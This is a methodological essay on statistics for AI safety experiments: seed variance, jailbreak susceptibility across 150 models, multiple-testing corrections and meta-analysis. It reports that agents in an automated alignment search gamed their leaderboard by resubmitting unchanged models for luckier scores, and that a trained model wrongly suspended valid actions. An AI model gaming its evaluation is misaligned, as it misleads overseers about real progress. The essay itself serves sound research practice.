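Training a model takes much more compute than asking it questions, so developers are tempted to repeat only the questions. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (Lin, 2026) defines the experimental unit as "the smallest entity independently sampled or manipulated", which depends on the design. For a claim about a training method, the unit is the training run. Analysing thousands of answers from one run as though each were a separate test of the method is a mistake called pseudoreplication.

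Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, measured how much the seed can change a safety score. They fine-tuned two small models, one from Meta and one from Mistral, on two ordinary question-and-answer datasets. Fine-tuning trains a finished model further on a smaller dataset, and it can weaken the model's safeguards even when the data is harmless. They fine-tuned each model on each dataset five times with different seeds, then gave every resulting model 440 unsafe instructions and recorded the share it carried out.

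In the most extreme case, that share was 0.73 with one seed and 0.82 with another. This nine-point gap is nearly as large as the largest effect in the six-model example, but it is the widest among many comparisons, and part of it comes from randomness in the answers. Fine-tuning made the models more harmful in every combination, so a single run would have been enough to show the direction of the main result. A single run might not have been enough for smaller questions, such as whether the Meta model does more harm when it picks its words more randomly. The average over five seeds suggested that it does, but the ranges overlapped so much that a single run could have given the opposite answer.

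The arithmetic shows why extra answers cannot replace extra runs. If a developer makes k training runs and puts the whole test to each of them m times, the variance of the average score is

σ²(run)/k + σ²(answers)/(km)

where σ(run) is the standard deviation between runs and σ(answers) is the standard deviation between repeats of the test on one trained model. Take 3.1 points for the first and 2 for the second. One run tested once has a standard error of 3.7 points. Testing that run 100 times brings it down only to 3.1, because m does not appear in the first term. Three runs tested once each have a standard error of 2.1.

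A narrow confidence interval can leave out the variation between training runs. In *Learning When to Withdraw* (2026), Abouzahra trained models to suspend a planned action when the evidence or authority behind it disappears. Two of the models differed only in the system prompt used during training. The one whose prompt included a named checking procedure agreed with the correct decisions 4.1 points more often on new kinds of scenario, with a 95 per cent interval of 1.4 to 6.7 points. This gain would usually count as significant, but Abouzahra calculated the interval by resampling the test scenarios and trained each version only once. The interval shows that one trained model is better than the other on such scenarios, but the difference could have come from chance variation in training rather than the procedure, so Abouzahra does not claim a reproducible advantage.

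Another comparison in the same study found a much larger difference. A model trained on the original set of examples wrongly suspended 26 of 34 actions that still had a valid justification, while three models trained on a richer set wrongly suspended at most one each. Abouzahra thinks a difference of this size is unlikely to come from the seed, but calls that a judgement, not an estimate. Two older models, trained on the original kind of examples under other settings, made 15 and 16 of these errors, so the problem seems real but its size is uncertain.

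Manoranjan, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *SHARD*, used another substitute for repeated runs. Their method has a model rewrite a sensitive request to bring out a legitimate need behind it, then give a safer and more helpful answer. They tested a version without training on seven models, split the test prompts into three equal parts and ran a t-test on the three results. Variation between prompts is the right thing to measure here, because the models don't change. But three parts give only two degrees of freedom, so significance depends heavily on how closely the parts happen to agree. For example, a simple instruction to assume that the user means well, which they tested for comparison, made Qwen3.5 27B more helpful by 10.6 points on one set of prompts, which was significant, and Qwen3.5 9B by 10.8 points, which was not.

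Manoranjan and colleagues also fine-tuned models on the rewritten answers and tested those results prompt by prompt, which uses the data much better. But the test still measures only how those trained models would do on other prompts, and a second round of fine-tuning could produce different models.

A developer with a fixed budget may have to choose between one run on each of five models and five runs on one model. Fraser and colleagues ask reviewers to keep this trade-off in mind. Five runs on one model support a claim only about that model. One run on each of five models can support a claim about the average across them, but it gives no estimate of how much results vary between runs, so the result for any single model can't be relied on by itself.

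### One hundred and fifty related models

Rerunning only the end of training with a new seed shows only some of the ways a model could have turned out differently. Developers train a language model in two main stages. In pretraining, the model learns from an enormous body of text. In post-training, which is much shorter, it learns to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. RealGuard, like Fraser and colleagues, varied the seed only in a last round of training on top of a finished model.

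Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026), in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, varied the seed in both pretraining and safety training. They started with 25 data recipes, meaning different ways of choosing and filtering the pretraining text, and pretrained three models on each recipe with different seeds. They then gave every pretrained model the same safety training twice, again with different seeds, which made 25 × 3 × 2 = 150 models of 1 billion parameters each. They tested every model 20 times on each of 3,212 jailbreak prompts and recorded how often it failed to refuse each one.

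To compare two models, they correlated these rates prompt by prompt and corrected for the random error from having only 20 answers. A correlation of 1 would mean the same prompts get past both models to the same relative degree.

| What the two models share | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| Data recipe and pretraining run (only the post-training seed differs) | 0.984 |
| Data recipe only | 0.811 |
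| Neither | 0.779 |

Repeating post-training on the same pretrained model produces very nearly the same weaknesses, while repeating pretraining on the same data produces noticeably different ones. Changing the data as well makes little further difference. This order held in all 25 recipes. Even when Chang and colleagues repeated one pretraining run twice from its original seed, models from the three runs correlated at only 0.844 on average, because tiny differences in how graphics processors carry out calculations build up over a long run.

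Correlations ignore how often a model fails overall, and that depends on other things. Chang and colleagues split the variance in the overall failure rate between the three sources:

| Source of variation | Share of variance | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Data recipe | 49% | 12% to 70% |
| Pretraining run | 32% | 16% to 59% |
| Post-training seed | 19% | 11% to 37% |

The data recipe has little effect on which prompts get through but probably a large effect on how many do. The intervals are wide because there are only 25 recipes, and it is unclear from the data whether the recipe or the pretraining run matters more. Most repeats of safety training vary only the post-training seed, which probably contributes least.

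Repeating pretraining reduces error more than repeating post-training alone. A single model's failure rate typically lies 3.44 points from the average for its data recipe. Averaging three models from separate pretraining runs reduces this error to 1.99 points. If the developer instead repeats post-training three times on one pretrained model, these shares imply an error of about 3.0 points, and no number of further repeats would bring it below about 2.7. When Chang and colleagues compared two data recipes using one model from each, 23 per cent of the time they got the opposite order to the one they found with the full set of models.

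Few developers can repeat pretraining. Chang and colleagues cite an experiment in which each run of a 7-billion-parameter model took about 15,000 GPU-hours, compared with 120 for a run of the largest RealGuard. Their own models are far smaller than leading systems, and all come from one family with the same design, so the exact shares may not apply to other models. The software that judged the answers also missed many refusals. It put the average failure rate at 53 per cent, and correcting that estimate with a sample of human labels lowered it to 28 per cent. The main pattern still held when two of the researchers labelled answers from four models by hand.

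The study also measures how safe models are, not how much an intervention changes their safety. If a developer trains the same pretrained model with and without an intervention and subtracts one score from the other, much of what is peculiar to that pretrained model may cancel out. How much cancels is unknown because every model in the study received safety training.

### How many models six related models are worth

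The same reasoning applies when a developer tests an intervention on several existing models. Models that share data, design or a pretrained ancestor may respond alike, and then the sixth result adds less than the first. Suppose n models have effects with the same variance σ², and any two of them have a correlation of r. The variance of their average is

σ²(1 + (n − 1)r)/n

For independent models r is zero and the variance is σ²/n. Related models therefore give an average as precise as one from a smaller number of independent models, namely

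n/(1 + (n − 1)r)

At r = 0.5, six models count as 6/3.5, or about 1.7, independent ones. Adding more models of the same kind hardly helps, because the effective number can never exceed 1/r, which is 2 here.

A value of 0.5 is plausible. In the study of 150 models, the data recipe accounts for 49 per cent of the variance in overall failure rates, so the failure rates of two models with the same recipe but separate pretraining runs have a correlation of 0.49. Six such models would be equivalent to 1.7 independent models, or anywhere from 1.3 to 3.8 given the interval for the 49 per cent. If the models also share a pretraining run, the correlation is 0.81 and six would be equivalent to 1.2. These figures are for failure rates, and the effects of an intervention could be more or less correlated. The prompt-by-prompt correlations of 0.779 and above are unsuitable for the formula because some prompts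 are harder than others for every model, which makes the correlations high even between models that share only their design and safety training.

Models from one family can also respond in opposite ways. When Manoranjan and colleagues tested two Mistral models on one set of prompts, their training-free method made the larger model 22 points more helpful and the smaller one 32 points less helpful. They suggest that the smaller model could not handle the original request, its rewritten version and the first answer at once. Counting the whole family as one model would have hidden this difference.

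The developer cannot estimate r from the six results alone and needs results from models outside the group. If all six models share something that raises the intervention's effect, all six results rise together and the differences between them stay the same. The results then agree more closely than results from unrelated models would, so their average looks more precise even though it is less precise. At r = 0.5, a standard 95 per cent confidence interval calculated from six effects would contain the average effect over the wider range of models only about 62 per cent of the time.

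This affects claims about averages and new models, but it does not weaken a claim about a named model, which rests on that model's own runs and answers. The Bonferroni and Holm corrections also remain valid.

Lin recommends treating results from fewer than five independent models as "essentially descriptive" and not generalising them beyond the models tested. The threshold of five is somewhat arbitrary, because precision improves steadily as models are added, with no jump at five. The effects in the six-model example have a standard deviation of about 4.5 points. With that spread, the 95 per cent interval for an average over independent models extends 11.2 points either side of the estimate for three models, 7.2 for four, 5.6 for five, 3.2 for ten and 2.1 for twenty. Lin acknowledges that no single cut-off separates safe from unsafe inference, and suggests about 20 models for methods that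 have to estimate how much models differ.

The advice is too strict if a developer applies it to claims about particular models. RealGuard exists at only three sizes, but the evidence for each size is fairly good. For claims about models in general, the rule is too lenient if a developer counts models without checking that they are independent. Six versions of one model pass a threshold of five, although they may provide less evidence than two independent models would. The seven models that Manoranjan and colleagues tested come from four families, so whether they pass depends on how similar models in the same family are. The six agents in *Mind the GAP* come from six developers, so they support a general claim better than six sizes of one model would.

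## Ten mitigations found by automated search: limiting the share of false findings

The RealGuard study included nine training runs, which gave little opportunity to pick a flattering result. AI agents can now try hundreds of training methods in two days, which makes picking the best one a source of error.

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents search for training methods to reduce ten faults, such as deception, giving in to jailbreaks and sycophancy (agreeing with the user against the evidence). For each fault, they chose one small open model with plenty of room to improve. Five agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each fault in parallel for up to 48 hours. For each attempt, an agent proposed a method, trained the model with it for about 30 minutes on one graphics processor, and posted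 the score on a leaderboard the other agents could read.

The agents tried to raise a score based on three to five benchmarks. For each benchmark, Chen and colleagues measured the share of the gap between the untrained model's result and a perfect one that the method closed. A rise from 60 to 90 per cent, for instance, closes three quarters of the gap. The overall score is the geometric mean of these shares, so it is zero if any result fails to improve.

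They then ran three tests. The first was a held-out benchmark, which the agents never saw and which tested for the same fault with different material. The second was Petri, an audit in which one AI model invents new scenarios, talks to the trained model for one, three or five turns, and rates its worst behaviour from 1 to 10. The third applied a chosen method to a larger model. For Petri and the larger model, they used whichever of the top three methods on each leaderboard did best on the held-out benchmark. They did not use Petri scores to choose the method.

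The first version of the paper, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (2026), gives the details for each fault:

| Fault | Small model | Methods tried | Best score (% of gap closed) | Larger model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection (obeying instructions hidden in data) | Qwen 2B | 151 | 79 | Qwen 4B |
| Sycophancy | Qwen 2B | 221 | 26 | Qwen 4B |
| Reward hacking (exploiting a stand-in for the real goal) | Qwen 2B | 44 | 96 | Qwen 4B |
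| Deception | Gemma 2B | 163 | 82 | Gemma 9B |
| Hallucination | Llama 3B | 200 | 40 | Llama 8B |
| Privacy violation | Phi 3.8B | 209 | 57 | Phi 14B |
| Jailbreaks | Phi 3.8B | 152 | 67 | Olmo 7B |
| Power seeking | Llama 3B | 162 | 41 | Phi 14B |
| Concealing uncertainty | Olmo 7B | 188 | 39 | Phi 14B |
| Social bias | Olmo 7B | 170 | 60 | Phi 14B |

On the held-out benchmark, the top method beat the untrained model for all ten faults. The gains carried over to the larger models, which were 1.8 to 4.7 times the size of the small ones, and Petri scores improved for almost every fault and conversation length. But each mitigation has been tried on only two models, and for six of the ten, both models belong to the same family. Chen and colleagues do not state how many training runs each result on a larger model is based on, so some of these results could be due to a lucky seed.

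### The best of 150

Chen and colleagues warn that the winning score is too high because it is the best of roughly 150. This selection bias also inflates the largest of six estimates, and it grows with the number of candidates. If all 150 methods were equally good, the best would look about 2.65 standard errors better than it really is. With the standard error of 2.5 points from the six-model example, the best of 150 useless methods would typically appear to gain 6.6 points. Tested as if it were the only candidate, it would have a p-value of about 0.008.

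The bias shrinks when the methods really differ. If their true effects have a standard deviation of τ and each estimate has a standard error of σ, the winner of 150 is too high on average by

2.65σ² / √(σ² + τ²)

When τ is three times σ, this is only 0.84σ. The methods in the study ranged from useless to very effective, so most of a winning score such as 82 per cent is probably real. Luck matters more when choosing between methods near the top, which may differ very little.

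In an extra experiment, Chen and colleagues took methods from four points on the deception leaderboard and gave each 100 Petri audits, where lower scores are safer. The untrained model scored 7.5, a method near the bottom 8.1, one near the middle 5.4 and the winner 5.7. Prompt injection showed a similar pattern, with 2.5 for the middle method and 2.1 for the winner. The researchers suggest several explanations, including a limit to how much these small models can improve, but the results would look the same if the upper half of the ranking depended largely on luck.

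Some agents tried to exploit the noise. Of the 1,601 methods, 39 involved cheating, and in 26 of those an agent resubmitted an unchanged model hoping for a better score. One agent called this "just a lottery on a fixed-quality model". One of these resubmissions reached the top three on its leaderboard, but none became a reported method.

Picking the best training run has the same effect as picking the best method. In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained a model 16 times on arithmetic answers with rewards assigned at random. Accuracy began at 13.5 per cent and rose by 4.5 points on average, but the best run finished at 80 per cent. The best result depends on how many runs a developer makes, so it is weak evidence of how the next run will turn out.

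A search can also find a method that truly raises the score on one benchmark but helps little on others. When Chen and colleagues let agents optimise for a single prompt-injection benchmark, the winning method closed 71 per cent of the gap there. It closed only 2 per cent of the gap on a second prompt-injection benchmark and widened it by 12 per cent on a third. Detecting this problem requires a different benchmark, because new questions from the first one would only show whether the score was lucky.

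An earlier automated search found methods whose gains did not carry over reliably to other tasks and models. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* describes agents that looked for better ways to train a strong model with a weaker one as its teacher. Each method was scored by how much of the gap to a model trained on correct answers it closed. According to The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task*, the best method closed 94 per cent of the gap on new mathematics tasks but 47 per cent on code, and the gains disappeared when Anthropic tried the approach on a production model.

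### Ten successes out of ten

If each winning method had an even chance of beating the untrained model on the held-out benchmark, all ten would do so one time in 1,024. The ten-out-of-ten result is therefore strong evidence that the search tends to find methods that work beyond the benchmarks it optimises. It is weaker evidence that the search nearly always succeeds, because a search with a 74 per cent success rate would still get ten out of ten one time in twenty.

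The result is also weak evidence that any single mitigation works. If nine of the ten worked and the tenth did nothing, all ten would still show an improvement half the time. The ten successes also aren't evidence that one mitigation works across many models, because each comes from a different mitigation. The sycophancy method has been tried on two Qwen models, and success against deception in Gemma does not show that the same mitigation would work in Llama.

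By the same arithmetic, the methods appear to make models worse at following instructions. To protect general ability, Chen and colleagues rejected any method that caused a clear drop on one of three ability tests. On the instruction-following test, a drop counted as clear only if it exceeded roughly 11 to 13 points. All ten reported methods passed, but the instruction-following score fell in all ten, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them. If the methods had no effect on this ability, the chance of ten falls out of ten would again be 1 in 1,024. The ten results are not fully independent, because some methods share a small model and its starting score, but even five independent falls, one per model, would happen by chance only one time in 32. Chen and colleagues accept that their check rules out a collapse in ability but does not show that ability is unchanged.

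### The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure

With 150 methods to test, a Bonferroni correction lowers the threshold to 0.05/150, or 0.0003. If the standard error is 2.5 points, a method that truly adds 7 points would pass only about one time in five. A developer looking for promising methods may prefer to accept a few false claims, as long as they make up a small share of the list. The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure limits the expected share of false claims, called the false discovery rate. *Why Prompt Optimization Works, and Why It Sometimes Doesn't* (2026) notes that exploratory research often uses it for this reason.

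The developer ranks the m p-values from smallest to largest and gives the k-th a threshold of 0.05k/m. The developer then checks each p-value in turn, starting with the largest, until one is at or below its threshold, and claims an effect for that model and every model with a smaller p-value. The table applies this procedure to the six-model example. Its last column is for a stricter version, explained below.

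| Rank | Model | p-value | Benjamini-Hochberg threshold | Adjusted p-value | Benjamini-Yekutieli threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 0.00006 | 0.0083 | 0.0004 | 0.0034 |
| 2 | B | 0.0027 | 0.0167 | 0.008 | 0.0068 |
| 3 | C | 0.0093 | 0.0250 | 0.019 | 0.0102 |
| 4 | D | 0.028 | 0.0333 | 0.042 | 0.0136 |
| 5 | F | 0.32 | 0.0417 | 0.38 | 0.0170 |
| 6 | E | 0.55 | 0.0500 | 0.55 | 0.0204 |

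E and F fail and D passes, so the developer claims an effect in A, B, C and D. Holm's procedure kept only the first three. It starts from the smallest p-value and stops at the first failure. Benjamini-Hochberg starts from the largest and stops at the first success, so a model can miss its own threshold and still be included if a model with a larger p-value passes. If the p-value for C had been 0.026, just above its threshold of 0.025, the developer could still have claimed an effect in C because D passed.

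The thresholds come from an estimate of the share of claims that are false. With a cut-off of 0.028, six useless models would produce 6 × 0.028, or 0.17, false claims on average. The developer makes four claims at that cut-off, so the estimated false share is 0.17/4, or 4.2 per cent, which is the adjusted p-value for D. *Visible Reasoning Is Not a Universal Optimizer* (2026), which applies the procedure to 252 comparisons, gives the general formula. The formula multiplies each p-value by m and divides by its rank, then replaces any result that exceeds a later one in the list with that smaller value.

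The guarantee holds when the tests are independent or when they have a form of positive dependence, meaning roughly that a low p-value in one test makes low p-values in the others more likely. Models tested on the same prompts will often meet this second condition, because an easy set of prompts raises all their scores. Scoring each model against the average of the six would violate it, because a gain by one model would then lower the others' scores.

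*Conduct Under Pressure* (2026), a study of how 60 models respond when a user pushes them, has a real case of negative dependence. It tests whether each of 17 features of the models' behaviour differs between the companies that built them. Of the 136 pairs of features, 65 are negatively correlated, partly because a model that stands firm in a conversation cannot also give way in it. The study therefore uses the Benjamini-Yekutieli procedure, which is valid under any dependence and divides every Benjamini-Hochberg threshold by 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/m. This procedure kept six of the 17 features, and Benjamini-Hochberg would have kept seven.

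For six tests the divisor is 2.45, and D no longer passes. Holm's procedure is also valid under any dependence between the tests, and it has a stronger guarantee and a higher threshold at each of the six ranks. A developer with only six models will therefore seldom gain anything from using Benjamini-Yekutieli.

### A weak promise for a short list

A false discovery rate of 5 per cent is an average over many imagined repeats of the study. In a single study with four claims, the false share can only be 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100 per cent. Suppose an intervention works strongly in three of six models and does nothing in the other three. If the tests are independent, Benjamini-Hochberg keeps the average false share to 2.5 per cent but produces at least one false claim in almost 10 per cent of repeats. Holm's procedure limits that chance to at most 5 per cent.

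The 5 per cent is also an average across the list, and some findings are more certain than others. The effect in model A is almost certainly real, but the effect in model D is much less certain, so someone who runs model D should not take 5 per cent as the chance that the claim about D is false.

A developer can make a doubtful result pass by adding easy tests. If the p-value for E were 0.045, E would rank fifth of six and miss its threshold of 0.0417. If the developer added 14 comparisons that were sure to succeed, E would rank 19th of 20 and pass, because its threshold would rise to 0.0475. Under Holm's procedure, its threshold would be 0.025 in both cases. The developer should decide which tests belong to the family before seeing any results.

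*LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (2026) shows how much the choice of correction procedure can matter with six models. The study altered each model's internal workings in three ways to test whether the same components drive both sycophancy and lying. One of these techniques, activation patching, has a significant effect in all six models after a Benjamini-Hochberg correction over all 18 results. The adjusted p-values imply that its effect would be significant in only four models under Holm's procedure. Three of the models are Gemmas and two are Llamas, so even an effect in all six would cover only three families.

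Limiting the share of false findings is more useful when the list of findings is longer. In *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning*, Mytsyk, Zhang and Krishnamurthy (2026) trained models to resist pressure from users without giving the models the correct answers. In their main model, the share of answers that flipped under pressure fell from 23 to 4 per cent. They made 26 training runs on five base models and ran 166 tests, 77 of which remained significant after the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure. At a false discovery rate of 5 per cent, about four of the 77 might be false, and Mytsyk and colleagues point out that the procedure doesn't identify which ones. The limit applies to the whole list, so false findings could be much more common among the results for a single base model.

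*LLM GerryMandering* (2026), a paper on auditing language models for bias, tested the corrections on data with planted effects. Holm's procedure flagged almost the same cases as Bonferroni's. Benjamini-Hochberg found more of the planted effects, but a much smaller share of its flagged cases were real.

### Screening first, then a fresh test

False leads do little harm if the developer tests every lead again before relying on it. A sensible plan is to screen widely with Benjamini-Hochberg, then test the shortlist on new data with a stricter rule. The second test needs to correct only for the number of mitigations on the shortlist. With four candidates, the Bonferroni threshold is 0.0125, and a useless mitigation would pass as an improvement about 0.6 per cent of the time.

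The second test usually has to be larger than the first. If D's true effect is 5.5 points, a repeat with the same standard error would pass this threshold only 38 per cent of the time. Raising that to 80 per cent takes about 2.3 times as much data. Even this estimate is optimistic, because D was shortlisted partly for its measured effect, which is therefore probably too high.

How much of a test must be new depends on the claim. For a claim about other models, the developer needs fresh questions, fresh training runs and models that played no part in the search. In the automated search, the larger models were tested on the same held-out benchmark that had helped to choose the method. If the method was chosen partly because it happened to suit those questions, its scores on the larger models could be inflated too. This effect is probably small because there were only three candidates, and it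 doesn't apply to the Petri results. But Petri is an independent check only while nobody optimises for it, so it could not serve as one in a separate experiment where Chen and colleagues used it as the score to improve.

A correction also can't account for choices that aren't in the list of tests. Mao and colleagues applied Holm's procedure to 290 tests but acknowledge that they chose the analyses after inspecting the results. Before an earlier experiment, they made 1,224 exploratory runs to choose a training set-up. For another experiment, they specified six tests in advance and corrected them separately, which makes their results stronger evidence.

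The automated search still lacks a test on new models, which would take fairly little compute. Training six new small models with each of the ten winning methods, using three seeds for each combination, would take 180 runs of about half an hour each. The search tried 1,601 methods. Correcting the existing results more strictly would not replace this test, because "no p-value adjustment changes what the test is a test of", as *Detecting Hidden Chain-of-Thought in Large Language Models* puts it.

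### Models released one after another

Benjamini-Hochberg needs all the p-values at once, but developers release models over months or years. If two more models were added to the six-model example and the intervention failed in both, the threshold for D would fall from 0.0333 to 0.025. The developer would have to withdraw the claim about D, perhaps long after people had started to rely on it.

Online false discovery control avoids this by fixing the threshold for each model before its result arrives and never revising a decision. The developer starts with a small allowance for false claims, uses some of it on every test and adds to it after every claim. In one simple version, the first model faces a threshold of 0.0125, and the threshold halves after each test. After a test that leads to a claim, the developer also adds 0.025 to the next threshold, or 0.0125 if it was the first claim. The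 sum of all thresholds so far, divided by the number of claims, then never exceeds 0.05.

If the six models arrive in the order A to F, the thresholds are 0.0125, 0.019, 0.034, 0.042, 0.046 and 0.023, and the developer claims effects in A, B, C and D. In the reverse order, the first five models fail as the threshold shrinks to 0.0008, and only A passes, at a threshold of 0.0004. A budget that shrinks more slowly would reduce this effect, but early failures always make later claims harder.

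The guarantee for this version assumes that the tests are independent. This is doubtful when each model is trained further from the last, or when the developer reuses the same prompts for every release. Using fresh prompts for each model would remove the second source of dependence and stop the developer from gradually fitting the intervention to a familiar test.

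## Six models in four set-ups: average effects and the next model

Corrections for multiple tests produce a list of models in which an intervention works. Someone who sets one policy for many models, or expects to replace the current model within months, also needs an average effect and a forecast for untested models. Medical researchers get both from meta-analysis, which combines several studies of the same question. The same methods apply to AI safety if we treat each model as one study.

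Gringras (2026), in *Safety Under Scaffolding*, measured how the software around a language model changes its safety scores. He tested six leading models in four set-ups:

- direct use, in which the model simply answers the question;
- ReAct, in which the model reasons in steps and can call simple tools, such as a calculator, before it answers;
- a critic, in which a second copy of the model checks the answer for unsafe, biased, sycophantic or false content, and the first copy can then revise it once;
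- map-reduce, in which the model splits the question into parts, answers each part separately and combines the results.

Only the critic resembles a mitigation. Developers use ReAct and map-reduce to make models more useful, so any change in safety is a side effect. The same statistical analysis still applies.

The 2,617 questions came from four benchmarks, which cover social bias, common misconceptions, sycophancy, and whether a model refuses harmful requests while answering harmless ones. After exclusions, 60,112 scored answers remained. The largest exclusion was Gemini's 2,000 sycophancy answers, which came from an older Gemini model, so Gemini's results cover only three benchmarks.

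| Model | Direct use (% safe) | ReAct (change in points) | Critic (change in points) | Map-reduce (change in points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 70.2 | 1.0 | 0.6 | −15.1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 73.4 | −0.8 | −3.9 | −6.9 |
| Llama 4 | 67.0 | 2.4 | 3.8 | 0.9 |
| Mistral Large 2 | 72.9 | −2.8 | −3.9 | −6.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 85.2 | −2.0 | −1.3 | −15.5 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 89.6 | −2.3 | −0.2 | 0.8 |
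| All answers pooled | 75.9 | −0.8 | −0.8 | −7.3 |

### A plan written in advance

Gringras pre-registered the study by filing a dated plan with a public registry before collecting the data. The plan set out his hypotheses, scoring rules and main analysis, so readers can check whether he chose an analysis before or after seeing the results.

The scoring method made a large difference to the results. The plan was for an AI judge to decide whether a model had refused a request, but an earlier version of the paper used a keyword search instead. When Gringras went back to the planned method, four of five exploratory findings turned out to be artefacts, exaggerations or the reverse of the truth. In one, an apparent 14-point drop for DeepSeek became a rise of almost 4 points.

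He still departed from the plan. He added Mistral as a sixth model before seeing the results, and replaced the planned statistical model with a simpler one. He also added the sycophancy benchmark late, after realising that the questions he had registered under that name tested factual knowledge. Because he lists these changes, readers can judge how much they matter. For example, leaving out Mistral changes the average map-reduce effect across models only from −7.0 to −7.2 points.

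The plan also recorded the predictions he got wrong. He expected no set-up to change scores on common misconceptions, but map-reduce lowered them by 19 points and the critic raised them by 4.

### Significant and equivalent to zero

ReAct and the critic each lowered the pooled safety rate by 0.8 points. Both changes are statistically significant after Holm's correction (p = 0.017), because with so many answers the test can detect even a very small difference. Gringras also concluded that both changes are equivalent to zero, which here means too small to matter rather than exactly zero.

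An equivalence test needs a margin, the largest effect the researcher is willing to ignore. Gringras set it at 2 points in either direction, the smallest difference he thought could plausibly affect a decision to deploy a model. The researcher usually runs two one-sided tests, one to rule out a loss of 2 points or more and one to rule out a gain of 2 points or more. If both succeed at the 5 per cent level, the researcher concludes that the effect lies within the margin. Checking whether a 90 per cent confidence interval fits inside the margin gives the same answer. The interval is 90 per cent because each test leaves 5 per cent on its own side.

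For ReAct the 90 per cent interval runs from −1.19 to −0.30 points, and for the critic from −1.37 to −0.28. Both intervals exclude zero and lie within a margin of ±2 points, but neither lies within ±1 point, so the researcher has to fix the margin before seeing the data.

An equivalence test can support the claim that an intervention has a negligible effect, which a non-significant result can't. In the six-model example, model E has an effect of 1.5 points and a 90 per cent interval of −2.6 to 5.6, so it fails the test. No model in the example could pass, because a standard error of 2.5 points makes the interval 8.2 points wide and the margin allows only 4. For an 80 per cent chance of showing equivalence when the true effect is zero, the developer would need a standard error of about 0.7 points, which takes roughly 13 times as many questions. A developer who only wants to rule out serious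 harm needs just one of the two one-sided tests, but model F would fail that too, because its data are compatible with a loss of 6.6 points.

An average effect can also be equivalent to zero when some of the effects it combines are not. The critic's pooled effect was −0.8 points, but it raised scores by 4.1 points on common misconceptions and 2.1 on sycophancy, left refusals almost unchanged, and lowered scores on social bias by 7.6. The bias benchmark asks questions about short passages, and when the passage contained the answer, accuracy fell from 84.9 to 67.9 per cent, apparently because the critic made models reluctant to give an answer that the text supported. The four separate results are more useful than the average to an operator deciding whether to add a critic.

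### Opposite effects on the same questions

The plan included a test of whether the set-ups affect all six models alike. It used a Wald statistic, which measures how far the models' responses depart from a shared pattern, relative to chance variation. Six models and three comparisons with direct use give the test 5 × 3 = 15 degrees of freedom, so the statistic would be about 15 if all the models responded alike. It was 493.2 (p < 10⁻⁹⁴). Without Opus, it was still 314.9, compared with an expected value of about 12.

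The contrast is starkest for sycophancy under map-reduce, where Opus lost 16.8 points and Llama gained 18.8 on the same questions. The pooled change over five models was 0.4 points and not significant. Opus and Llama are the extremes, chosen after seeing the results, but each change is more than five standard errors from zero, so chance can't explain either.

The starting points explain part of the contrast. Used directly, Opus resisted sycophancy in 49.0 per cent of its answers and Llama in 11.0 per cent. Under map-reduce, the figures were 32.2 and 29.8 per cent. The gap shrank from 38 points to less than 3, so map-reduce seems to have moved the two models towards a similar level. Across 23 combinations of model and benchmark, Gringras found that higher scores in direct use tended to go with larger losses under map-reduce. He warns that this pattern can arise simply because the change is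 calculated from the starting score.

Some of the loss may also come from the test format. Three of the four benchmarks are multiple-choice, and map-reduce usually dropped the answer options when it split a question. On a sample of 200 questions, putting the options back recovered 40 to 91 per cent of the loss in four models and none in Llama. Differences between models can therefore reflect the test format's effect on each model as well as how safe the model is.

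### Resampling questions and resampling models

The 95 per cent interval for map-reduce is narrow, at −8.1 to −6.4 points. Gringras obtained it by bootstrapping, which involved drawing 2,617 questions at random from the original set, allowing repeats, and recalculating the effect, 2,000 times over. The interval covers the middle 95 per cent of the results. Every draw included the same six models, so the interval shows how much the effect would vary with other questions but not with other models.

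He also repeated the analysis without Opus, because he had used Opus to build most of the testing software. The effect shrank to −5.6 points, outside the original interval. Removing one model changed the result more than we would expect from drawing a new set of questions.

The narrow interval is correct for the average over these six models. It misleads only if a reader takes it to cover models in general. Gringras resampled models in only one analysis, which estimated the reliability of a single overall safety score rather than an average effect. On a scale from 0 to 1, the estimate was 0.25, with an interval from 0.00 to 0.88.

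*Decision Models for Multilingual Emotion Classification* (2026) distinguishes two kinds of claim about datasets, in wording that would also suit models. A result holds "on our datasets" if the average over the tested datasets is significant. It is "generalisable to new datasets" only if it is also significant in a random-effects meta-analysis, which treats the tested datasets as a sample from a larger population.

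### Common-effect and random-effects averages

The simplest meta-analysis assumes that the intervention has exactly the same true effect in every model, so that only chance makes the results differ. This is the common-effect model. It weights each result yᵢ by 1/σᵢ², where σᵢ is its standard error, so precise results count for more. The standard error of the average is

1 / √( Σ 1/σᵢ² )

In the six-model example the standard errors are all 2.5 points, so the average is the plain mean, 4.75 points. Its standard error is 2.5/√6, or 1.02, and the 95 per cent interval runs from 2.75 to 6.75.

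Cochran's Q tests the assumption of a common effect:

Q = Σ (yᵢ − average)² / σᵢ²

If k results differed only by chance, Q would be about k − 1. For the six models, Q is 16.3 against an expected 5 (p = 0.006), so a common effect is implausible. The interval of 2.75 to 6.75 still describes the average over these six models, as the bootstrap interval does for map-reduce. Mátrai, Kói and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the properties of the prediction interval in random-effects meta-analysis*, consider a common effect very rare in medicine and social science, even when the estimated differences between studies are zero.

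A random-effects meta-analysis lets the true effects differ, assuming that they follow a normal distribution with mean μ and variance τ² (tau-squared). Each measured effect is the true effect plus its own error, with variance σᵢ². The weights become 1/(σᵢ² + τ²), which are closer to equal than in a common-effect analysis, because measuring one model very precisely reveals little about the others.

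Because the standard errors are equal, we can estimate τ² by subtracting the variance due to chance from the variance of the six measured effects. The measured effects have a variance of 20.4, and chance accounts for 2.5², or 6.25. This leaves an estimate of 14.1 for τ², so τ, the standard deviation of the true effects, is about 3.8 points. Partial pooling can also use τ² to improve the estimate for each model.

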